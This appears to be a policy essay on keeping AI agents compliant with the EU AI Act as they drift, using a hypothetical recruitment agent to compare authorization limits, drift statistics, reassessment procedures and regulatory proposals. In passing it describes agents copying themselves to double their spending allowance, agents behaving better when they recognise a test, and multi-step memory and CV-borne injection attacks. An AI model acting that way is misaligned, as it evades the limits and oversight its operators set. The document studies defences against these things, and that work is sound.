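Until someone has established whether an agent is still within its tolerances, the employer can reduce what it may do. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate two limits that a user sets when granting permission. The *ceiling* is the most the agent may ever do under that permission. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the permission survives. At any time, the agent's active authority is

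*P*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*

where *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> is the authority proposed for it and *B* is the ceiling. Authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if specified evidence supports the increase, and never beyond *B*.

For the recruitment agent, the ceiling might include ranking applicants, booking interviews and sending rejections that a recruiter has approved. The envelope might cover new memory entries but not a new model. If the host replaced the model, the permission would lapse even though the agent had not requested any new actions. A long record of good results would not raise the ceiling, because the agent helps to produce that record and could benefit from it.

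Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling if an outside monitor sees every relevant action and correctly identifies its effects. They have not run experiments. The proof also concerns only which actions an agent takes, so an agent could produce an unfair ranking without exceeding its ceiling.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority more closely to test results. Evidence counts only while it is valid and applies to the current situation. If the employer starts hiring nurses, tests of the recruitment agent on accounts vacancies might still be valid but would not apply, so the agent might have to go back to making recommendations.

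Shajari also deals with actions approved before the agent's authority changed. Each change in authority advances a counter called the *authority epoch*, and each approval records the epoch in which it was given. Suppose a recruiter approves a rejection at noon, in epoch 41, and the email waits in the four-hour outbox. At one o'clock, a drift test fails, the agent loses the right to send rejections, and epoch 42 begins. At four, the gateway to the mail server blocks the email because its approval dates from epoch 41.

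Shajari tested a gateway in a simulated trading system, and it rejected outdated orders. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that it would reduce authority at the right moments, which depends on the tests that supply the mechanism's evidence.

### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

An agent that can copy or rewrite itself could get around these limits without breaking any of them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent allowed to spend 100 units. It produces two modified versions of itself. Each passes its own check and inherits the allowance, so together they can spend 200. A recruitment agent limited to 50 rejections a day could likewise reach 100 by starting a copy for a second vacancy.

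Zhu and Wang propose that a ledger outside the agents should record every version and its parent, with these rules:

- *Replacement:* the old version loses its authority in the same step in which the new one gains it.
- *Copying:* the copies share what remains of the original's allowance.
- *Revocation:* withdrawing a version's authority also cuts off every version descended from it, including copies that are offline at the time.
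- *Rollback:* a restored version counts as a new one, needs a new authorisation and does not get back what it has already spent.

Two agents with the same hash can have different authority, since one may be the current version and the other an old copy that somebody has restarted. Both implementations of Zhu and Wang's software made the right decision in all 32 prescribed cases. Zhu and Wang also connected the software to two existing self-modifying systems. The results show that the bookkeeping works for the prescribed cases, but it does not assess whether a new version is any good.

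An agent also needs a new behavioural test after a rollback, because memories, search indexes and outside files can retain an update's influence after its source is gone (*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

### Testing for drift

Suppose the assessment found that the recruitment agent attempts a prohibited action, such as quoting a confidential reference to an applicant, in 0.5% of its runs. If nothing has changed, 1,000 live runs should contain about 5 attempts. The number will vary by chance, and 8 would not be unusual. But 12 or more would occur in only about 1 in 200 batches of 1,000 runs, so the provider could reasonably set an alarm at 12.

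This threshold rarely raises a false alarm, but it also misses a lot:

| True rate | Expected in 1,000 runs | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (unchanged) | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 30% |
| 1.5% | 15 | 82% |
| 2% | 20 | 98% |

If the rate of prohibited actions doubled, the test would miss it about 70% of the time. A lower threshold would detect more real changes and raise more false alarms.

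The calculation also treats the 0.5% as exact, when it probably came from a limited test. If the assessor saw 5 prohibited actions in 1,000 runs and the provider now sees 12 in 1,000, a difference that large in this direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. That is much weaker evidence of drift. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Fisher's exact test for comparisons of this kind and gives a formula for the number of runs needed:

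*n* = (*z*<sub>1−α</sub> + *z*<sub>1−β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>b</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>b</sub>) + *p*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)] / *δ*²

Here *p*<sub>b</sub> and *p*<sub>c</sub> are the old and new pass rates, *δ* is the difference between them, and the *z* values depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm (*α*) and a missed change (*β*). The provider needs about 3,700 runs at the assessment and another 3,700 now to detect a rise in prohibited actions from 0.5% to 1%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the change.

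Very rare faults need far more. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the fault is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the provider must make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 29,956

That means about 30,000 runs without a fault. An employer that sends 300 rejections a week would need 100 weeks to collect them. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean runs are enough for a fault rate of 1 in 100.

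A faulty system can easily pass a smaller test. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in exams of 100 attempts and rejected any skill that caused even one safety stop. A skill that causes a safety stop in 1% of attempts would pass such an exam 37% of the time. When the researchers tested four borderline skills on 300 new layouts, they concluded that one had probably failed its exam through bad luck.

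Kaur suggests reducing the number of runs needed by using tests that a faulty system will probably fail and a sound one will probably pass. In one illustrative calculation, a harm occurs once in 1,000 ordinary prompts, while a test procedure provokes it in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% on a safe one. A single attempt that provokes no harm then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The provider of the recruitment agent could look for such tests by planting harmful corrections in some copies of the agent and seeing which applications expose them. These tests would be efficient at detecting the faults the provider had thought of, but would provide little evidence about others.

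### Why live data prove less

The calculation for 30,000 runs assumes that the fault rate is the same for every run. Over 100 weeks, the recruitment agent would store about 210,000 memory entries, so a clean record from the first year might no longer describe the running agent. Testing a frozen copy avoids this problem, but the results apply only to that copy. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn.

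Memory causes a further problem when an attack takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four stages, where an agent failed all ten test attempts at each stage. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An applicant could benefit from retained progress in this way by sending the recruitment agent a series of messages that each leave a note in its memory. Even the limit of 10 assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

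Repeating a test increases the number of false alarms. If the provider applies the threshold of 12 to 1,000 new runs every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>52</sup> ≈ 23%

With 200 employers, the provider would get about one false alarm a week. If each alarm withdrew the right to send rejections, recruiters would soon ask for a higher threshold.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that a common method of checking for drift, which runs a test with a nominal 5% risk of error after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses an *e-process*, which works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and if nothing has changed, the bets do not make money on average. The chance that the total *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20,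 however often someone checks. A provider that raises an alarm only when the total reaches 20 could therefore check the agent every day and keep the lifetime risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

Many providers use a second language model to score an agent's work, and that model can change too. Li's system regularly gives the scoring model a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Because the examples stay the same, a shift in the model's scores for them means the scoring model has changed. The system recognised a silent change of model version in all 60 runs and a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120.

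Drift within a conversation has proved harder to detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. On the first of these, one rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 dialogues with drift and 6 of 12 without it. On the second, it did so in 16 of 18 with drift and 3 of 12 without it. Another rule detected drift in only 6 of the 18 drifting dialogues on the first model and 1 of 18 on the second. A provider should therefore test a drift detector on its own agent, by deliberately introducing changes, before relying on it.

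Finally, the test cases may not resemble the agent's real work. If only 2% of 30,000 clean runs involve applicants with career breaks, the provider has 600 relevant runs, enough to show that faults affecting this group occur in fewer than about 1 in 200 of its runs. *Experience Rot* adds that histories written by researchers can contain procedures the agent would not have recorded itself, and recommends testing with the agent's own records.

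Test results can also stop predicting real results over time. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proposes checking a random share of changes against live outcomes, even when the tests look good. In one of its simulations, a monitor that used only the changes already selected for live trials detected this failure in 1.7% of runs. The recruitment agent's provider could have people review a random sample of rejected applications for the same reason.

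### A reassessment procedure

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, offers the most detailed scheme for deciding what to retest after a change. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the parts of the configuration it depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how important the changed part is to that evidence:

| Importance of the changed part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
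|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the recruitment agent's model changed, the provider would have to repeat the ranking tests but could keep the evidence that the database account is read-only. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a similar principle in aviation, where the need to requalify a software tool depends on whether a change affects the link between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives.

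Srivastava's table does not cover the accumulation of many very small changes, and the scheme leaves each organisation to set its own limit. For an agent with a memory, that limit is probably the most important number in the whole procedure. A version for the recruitment agent could look like this, with figures that the provider would have to justify:

1. *Baseline.* At the assessment, the provider stores the manifest, a copy of the memory, the test results and the tolerances, and names the person who will decide on any reassessment.
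2. *Triggers.* A reassessment starts when the manifest's hash changes, when 1,000 runs contain 12 or more prohibited actions, when the shortlisting gap for career breaks exceeds five points, after 5,000 new memory entries, or after 90 days.
3. *Interim limits.* The control layer immediately withdraws the right to send rejections, and the harness stores new corrections without using them. The agent can still rank applicants and draft emails.
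4. *Retest.* The provider copies the running configuration, identifies the affected evidence and repeats those tests with both the old and the current memory.
5. *Decision.* Within ten working days, the named person renews the approval, restricts the agent, orders a repair or withdraws it, and records the reasons and a new expiry date. If the change is a substantial modification, the agent also needs a new conformity assessment.

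At 300 entries a day, the memory limit alone would trigger a reassessment about every 17 days. With 200 employers, the provider would start about 12 reassessments a day, so it would have to automate most of the retests. The provider might also apply the interim limits only after a failed test or a change in the hash, since suspending rejections every 17 days for routine checks would make the agent hard to use.

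*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise sets how long an assessment is valid and provides a machine-readable list of changes that invalidate it, including the removal of a critical control. But there is little evidence on how well such schemes work. Srivastava says the register of evidence and the decision rules have not been empirically validated, and illustrates them with an invented refund agent. All 25 attempts to force an excessive refund fail, but the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 13.7%. This is above the 10% limit, so the claim that the control works remains unresolved.

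*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) tests the cycle of approval, retesting and withdrawal on a simpler problem. Under its procedure, a word is approved for use between two agents only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that they disagree about it in at most 5% of cases. In a simulation with six colour words, drift raised disagreement from 2.2% to 4.6% without retesting. Regular retesting removed the affected words and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but reduced the average number of approved words from 4.4 to 3.5. This supports withdrawing only the part of an approval that has failed. However, agreement between two agents is much easier to measure than a fair ranking, and nobody appears to have tried the full procedure on an agent in everyday use.

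Who makes the decision also affects whether the limits hold. For systems that could do serious harm, Srivastava requires the approver to be neither the person who runs the evaluation nor the person responsible for the business. A provider with ten employees may struggle to find someone independent, and a customer who wants rejections sent by Friday will put pressure on that person. An approval should therefore expire by default. If the named person has not decided by the deadline, the agent continues to draft rejections, but the recruiters have to send them.

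## Proposals for changing what is assessed

The AI Act sets no expiry date for conformity assessments that providers carry out themselves, as the recruitment agent's provider does, and it does not require those providers to follow a reassessment procedure of this kind. Proposals for filling the gap range from better guidance on the present law to new rules for agents. They differ mainly in whether the assessment would cover a fixed version of the agent, a permitted range of behaviour or the agent's current performance.

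To compare the proposals, suppose the recruitment agent has worked for one employer for six months. It has stored about 55,000 memory entries and is still called version 2.3. Applicants with career breaks are now eight percentage points less likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants without them. This gap was zero when the agent was assessed, and the provider, a company with ten employees, had set a limit of five points.

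| Proposal | Who carries the duty | Evidence needed | Cost for a small provider | The agent after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the law and add guidance | The provider, which classifies its own changes | A record of changes, with reasons | Lowest | Needs a new assessment, if the provider notices the gap |
| Exclude agents with untraceable drift | The provider | Saved memory states, drift limits and repeatable tests | Cheap storage, expensive tests | Must go if the provider cannot trace the gap |
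| Freeze the agent between releases | The provider, for each release | Tests of one configuration, with an expiry date | New tests for every release | Has no such gap, because it has not used the corrections |
| Assess a range in advance | The provider, perhaps with an outside assessor | Limits on results and a rule for admitting changes | High before the first sale, lower later | Stops using new corrections at five points |
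| Make conformity continuous | The provider, with data from employers | Current results and news of outside threats | Permanent | Loses some authority in the fourth month, if the gap grew steadily |
| Write rules for agents | Providers, employers and tool suppliers | Live information on actions and permissions | Depends on the rules | Depends on whether the rules cover results |

### Keep the present law and explain it

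The European Commission thinks the Act's existing definitions cover agents. It may develop further strategies "if need be", and it has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security. This position is reasonable because, according to Nannini and colleagues, lawmakers deliberately defined AI systems by what they do so they would not have to update the definition whenever the technology changed.

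CERRE would also keep the law, but wants guidance that both engineers and lawyers can use. Under its criteria, a change would probably affect compliance if it added functions that create new or greater risks, or significantly altered the system's performance or properties such as bias and robustness. The guidance could add numerical thresholds where feasible, along with examples and a flowchart like those in EU guidance on medical software. By these criteria, the recruitment agent's eight-point gap would count as a significant change in bias, even though its program is the same.

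The provider would still have to notice the gap. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation duties into questions for providers of recruitment systems. A provider must explain how it distinguishes relevant changes from minor ones and what it records about each, such as the date, the person responsible and the justification. At one minute per entry, recording this for 55,000 memory entries would take more than 900 hours. The provider would probably class each entry as minor, which would be reasonable for any single entry.

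Guidance also leaves the decision with the company that would have to pay for a new assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act's reliance on self-assessment and cites a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study concerned the Act's risk categories and predates the final text, so it supports clearer guidance at least as much as it supports outside assessment. CERRE's periodic check on accumulated small updates would deal with part of the problem, and a small provider could probably afford one a year, but a yearly check would leave the eight-point gap in place for another six months.

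### Keep untraceable agents out of high-risk uses

Nannini and colleagues argue that providers cannot place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market, and they call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". A provider has to show that its system still behaves as it did in the assessment. If the provider cannot detect a change in behaviour, it cannot meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

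The claim dates from April 2026, before the Omnibus postponed most of these requirements to December 2027, so its timing is wrong for recruitment. It is more convincing as a reading of what the Act will require of new systems from December 2027.

It also covers fewer agents than it first appears to, because an agent may drift as long as the provider can trace the drift. At a minimum, according to Nannini and colleagues, the provider saves the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compares its behaviour with the assessed baseline, receives an automatic alert when drift passes a limit, and has a written procedure for deciding whether the change is a substantial modification. If the recruitment agent's provider kept monthly copies of the memory, it could run the same applications through each copy and find out when the gap passed five points. With only the current memory, it could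 measure the gap but not tell when or why it arose.

However, saved copies create a privacy problem. Nannini and colleagues also report the Spanish data protection authority's view that an agent's memory needs strict retention periods and that people must be able to have their data erased from it. A copy saved in March would still contain applicants' details that the employer had since deleted. The provider would need to remove those details from the old copies too, which might change how the copies behave.

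A more serious difficulty is that suitable tests may not exist. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that providers cannot yet acquire the evaluation tools they need to show that multi-agent systems meet the requirements on drift. If no provider can produce the evidence, the rule amounts to a ban on such systems, including any that would treat applicants more fairly than recruiters do. Their argument implies that the burden of proof still lies with the provider, and that a lack of good tests does not make a product compliant.

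That reply is reasonable for a network of agents whose effects nobody can measure, but it is weaker for the single recruitment agent, because the provider can measure shortlisting rates with existing methods. The Act also requires "appropriate" accuracy and proportionate oversight, so a court might accept less than complete traceability. A ten-person company could afford to store the copies, but it might have to leave the market if it also had to run full tests for each of its 200 customers.

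### Freeze the agent between releases

The provider could avoid most drift by storing recruiters' corrections without using them until the next release. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) develops a strict version of this idea. It treats conformity as a claim that one frozen configuration, including its memory, fails less often than a stated limit on a declared mix of tasks. The claim has a confidence level and an expiry date. It lapses, and a fallback takes over, if the configuration changes, monitoring raises an alarm, or the expiry date passes. The recruitment agent's fallback might be to have recruiters rank the applications themselves.

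The declared mix of work matters because a frozen agent can still fail on new kinds of work. An employer might declare that 90% of its vacancies are in accounts, where the agent does well, when half are in nursing. deVadoss would compare the declaration with the agent's real work and charge a penalty for the difference. The penalty limits how much failure the employer can hide, but no finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice.

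An agent might also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss therefore proposes that the auditor secretly select real cases in advance, so the agent cannot tell which ones will be judged. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the selection beforehand and reveals the selection afterwards, which lets anyone check that it has not changed. The method fails if the employer controls who judges the results, so the judges have to be independent.

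The method also needs large samples to check for faults that affect small groups. To show with 95% confidence that faults affect fewer than 1% of applicants with career breaks, an auditor needs at least 299 faultless cases from that group. If one applicant in ten has had a career break, a random sample would need about 2,990 applications. An employer that receives 300 applications a week would take ten weeks to collect them. An agent that kept learning would store another 21,000 entries in that time, so the auditor would no longer be testing the same agent unless it was frozen.

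Freezing delays good corrections along with bad ones. If a recruiter explains on Monday that a foreign accounting qualification is valid, the agent will still treat it as invalid on Tuesday. More frequent releases would shorten the delay, but each one needs new tests, which a small provider may not be able to afford. The provider also cannot freeze a model or tool that another company controls, and can only end its claim when it detects a change.

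Switching to the fallback has drawbacks too. Suppose a faulty agent misjudges 8% of applications and recruiters working alone misjudge 5%. Withdrawing the agent prevents three errors per 100 applications, so it is worthwhile only if 100 manual reviews cost less than three errors. deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only the AI system's failures will always favour withdrawal, however much the alternative costs. All of deVadoss's numerical evidence is synthetic, so it does not show how large these costs are in practice.

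### Assess a range of behaviour in advance

Another proposal would let an agent change, but only in ways assessed before its first sale, as with a medical device's change control plan. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies this to an agent that works on credit decisions. The agent can change only its harness, and only through a fixed set of edits. A gate tests each proposed edit, admits or rejects it under a fixed rule, and records the decision in a tamper-evident log before the edit takes effect.

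The provider can describe the possible harnesses and the admission rule in its technical documentation without predicting which edits the agent will make. The paper argues that this makes the changes "pre-determinable", which would bring them within the Act's exception for systems that keep learning. This is probably the best way to fit an adaptive agent within the present law. The precise, testable statements of intended purpose that Ferrario calls for would also help. For example, a provider could replace "supports recruitment", which sets no testable limit, with "ranks applicants for accounts jobs, with a gap of at most five points for career breaks".

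Free-text memory fits this design badly, because recruiters phrase their corrections however they like. The provider could instead offer a menu that lets a recruiter raise or lower the weight of relevant experience within set limits. The menu would block a general remark about people with career breaks, but also a useful explanation that no menu item covers. The gate would also have to test corrections in batches and against the original baseline. If it tested them one at a time, it would probably admit them all, because no single correction has a measurable effect.

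Under the present Act, the recruitment agent's provider would set the range itself and could choose generous limits. Requiring an outside assessor to approve them, as the FDA's system does, would make the limits more credible but would need a change in the law and enough qualified assessors. The provider would also have to pay much of the cost before it had any customers. Manufacturers of medical AI, who often have more money than a ten-person software company, have rarely used such plans.

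### Make conformity continuous

A system can also become unsafe when nobody has changed it. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues this about the Cyber Resilience Act in *Certifying Ghosts*. Under the Act, a manufacturer assesses a product once and reassesses it only after a substantial modification. But attackers can now use AI agents to find flaws quickly and cheaply in a product that passed every check. In one dataset the paper cites, the median time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

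Mayoral-Vilches proposes revalidating products regularly and judging them against an updated account of what attackers can do. A major change in threats would reopen the assessment even if the product had stayed the same. A certificate would then show that a product was being continuously defended, rather than how secure it was on one day.

Mayoral-Vilches writes about AI agents as attackers and defenders, but the idea transfers quite easily to regulated products. If someone published a new way of hiding instructions in CVs that defeated the usual filters, every recruitment agent that relied on those filters would need a new test. A wave of redundancies that changed who was applying could also trigger one. The continuous checks could have revealed the eight-point gap in the fourth month.

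The supporting experiment tested a defensive system that includes an AI agent on two robots. With the system in place, the share of objectives an attacker achieved fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The results come from controlled evaluations, and Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops security agents of this kind. The results are evidence that the defence works against the attacks tested, but not that a legal duty of continuous conformity would work.

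A provider under this regime could never finish its assessment, which would be hardest on small companies. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the cost would fall unevenly, but replies that a small model running on a company's own computers defended as well as a leading one. This helps with the cost of security but not much with that of discrimination, where the main expense is collecting outcomes from 200 employers and having people judge which applicants were equally qualified. Someone other than the provider would also have to decide which outside changes count, because each provider could otherwise decide that the latest attack did not concern its own product.

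### High-risk uses that nobody chose

All these proposals work best when someone has assessed the system for a known purpose, which may not be true of a general office assistant. CERRE describes a company where HR staff rank candidates themselves but use an assistant to summarise CVs, and perhaps to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. It is unclear when such use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold would make many ordinary employers providers, while a high one could let the assistant do most of the ranking without anyone having assessed it for that purpose.

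The Act is even harder to apply when an assistant enters a high-risk use through its own actions. A manager who asks it to "sort out the vacancy in accounts" may want a job advertisement but receive a ranked list of applicants. CERRE asks the Commission to explain how the Act applies in such cases and how the assistant's provider and the employer should share responsibility.

The European Commission's draft guidelines already cover assistants that providers market for all kinds of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The unresolved case is an assistant that ranked job applicants even though the provider had excluded recruitment and the employer had told staff not to use it for that. The Act's duties to report serious incidents and correct non-compliant systems apply to high-risk systems, so the provider would have to report and correct this as a fault only if the assistant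 is high-risk.

The duty could go to whoever grants the relevant access. An employer that connects the assistant to its applicant database has made a deliberate choice, even if it did not choose to have applicants ranked. The provider could also block the scoring of named applicants unless the customer has bought an assessed recruitment function. Neither measure is complete, since a manager can attach CVs to a message. A crude block might also stop the assistant from comparing suppliers. Both measures would still cost a small provider much less than assessing a general assistant for every use in Annex III.

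Chains of agents raise a related problem. Suppose one company's agent extracts job histories from CVs, the recruitment agent ranks the candidates, and a third company's agent books interviews. After an update, the first agent starts leaving out part-time jobs, and the recruitment agent reads the missing years as career breaks. Each agent may still pass its own tests. CERRE finds it unclear where in such a chain the substantial modification takes place, or how the providers and the company that connected their systems should divide responsibility.

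The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the draft guidelines address systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. But Nannini and colleagues find that the draft standards do not cover delegation between agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers in use. A provider that followed the standards would therefore get no presumption of compliance for those risks. CERRE also points out that two rules on cooperation conflict. Under one, a company that forbids high-risk uses of its system need not help someone who turns it into a high-risk system. The other requires component suppliers to help the provider of a high-risk system, without that exception.

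The employer, like the hospital with its four systems, is often the only party that can test the whole chain. It could, for instance, send the same invented CVs through the chain before and after each update. A small employer might prefer to buy the three agents as a package from one company that accepts responsibility for the combination.

### Write rules for agents

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act focuses too much on separate models and systems, when an agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings. It suggests regulating those surroundings, partly through existing contract, tort and financial law, and letting authorities monitor how agents behave on an ongoing basis. Companies that make tools for agents fall largely outside the Act's main categories, and what they must disclose is set mostly by contract. The AI Office or another central body could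 also pool information that no single company in the supply chain has.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that when regulators restrict a model, the company can say that it has shut the model down and is using another. A rule that applied to the agent's access would still apply after the switch. For example, an authority could bar an agent from the open internet until its provider had fixed a safety problem, whichever model the agent used.

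California and New York instead place their heavier duties on large developers, which avoids having to classify each system. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that such laws may miss capable agents from smaller companies. The recruitment agent's provider, which has ten employees, would be one such company.

Rules for agents would need a workable definition of "agent", and the Commission notes that people use the word for different things. A provider might split its product into two programs and argue that neither is an agent. Lawmakers could avoid this by attaching duties to particular permissions, such as the power to send rejections. Permission rules alone would not cover the eight-point gap, because the recruitment agent's permissions have not changed in six months. The rules would also have to cover the results for applicants, which raises the same measurement problems as the other proposals.

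*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that new rules cannot solve the monitoring problem without more staff, expertise and technical infrastructure. It reports base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical staff at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. If the EU cannot recruit people who understand agents, a detailed law may produce more reports than the EU can check. This risk is a reason to choose a few duties that an inspector can test, though it does not show that the present duties are the right ones.

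### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Researchers could test some of these disputed claims. Nannini and colleagues doubt that providers can yet demonstrate conformity when multi-agent systems drift, while the credit agent's design relies on a gate to recognise acceptable edits. Researchers could plant harmful corrections in copies of real agents and record how many each monitoring method finds, how long it takes and what it costs. To test CERRE's concern that frequent reassessment would discourage improvements, they could compare how often providers update high-risk systems and similar systems outside the strict rules, starting in December 2027.

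Other disputes would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose a test shows that the recruitment agent's gap is between two and eight points. One person might suspend the agent because the gap may exceed five points, and another might keep it running until the evidence is clearer. They disagree about whether applicants or the provider should bear the uncertainty.

They might also disagree about the right comparison. If recruiters working alone produced a ten-point gap, an agent with an eight-point gap would be an improvement, but it would still disadvantage qualified people and could do so at 200 employers at once. Rules that cost less to follow help small providers enter the market, but may also mean fewer checks to protect applicants. More testing would inform these choices better, but someone still has to set the limit, and under the present Act the provider mostly does.
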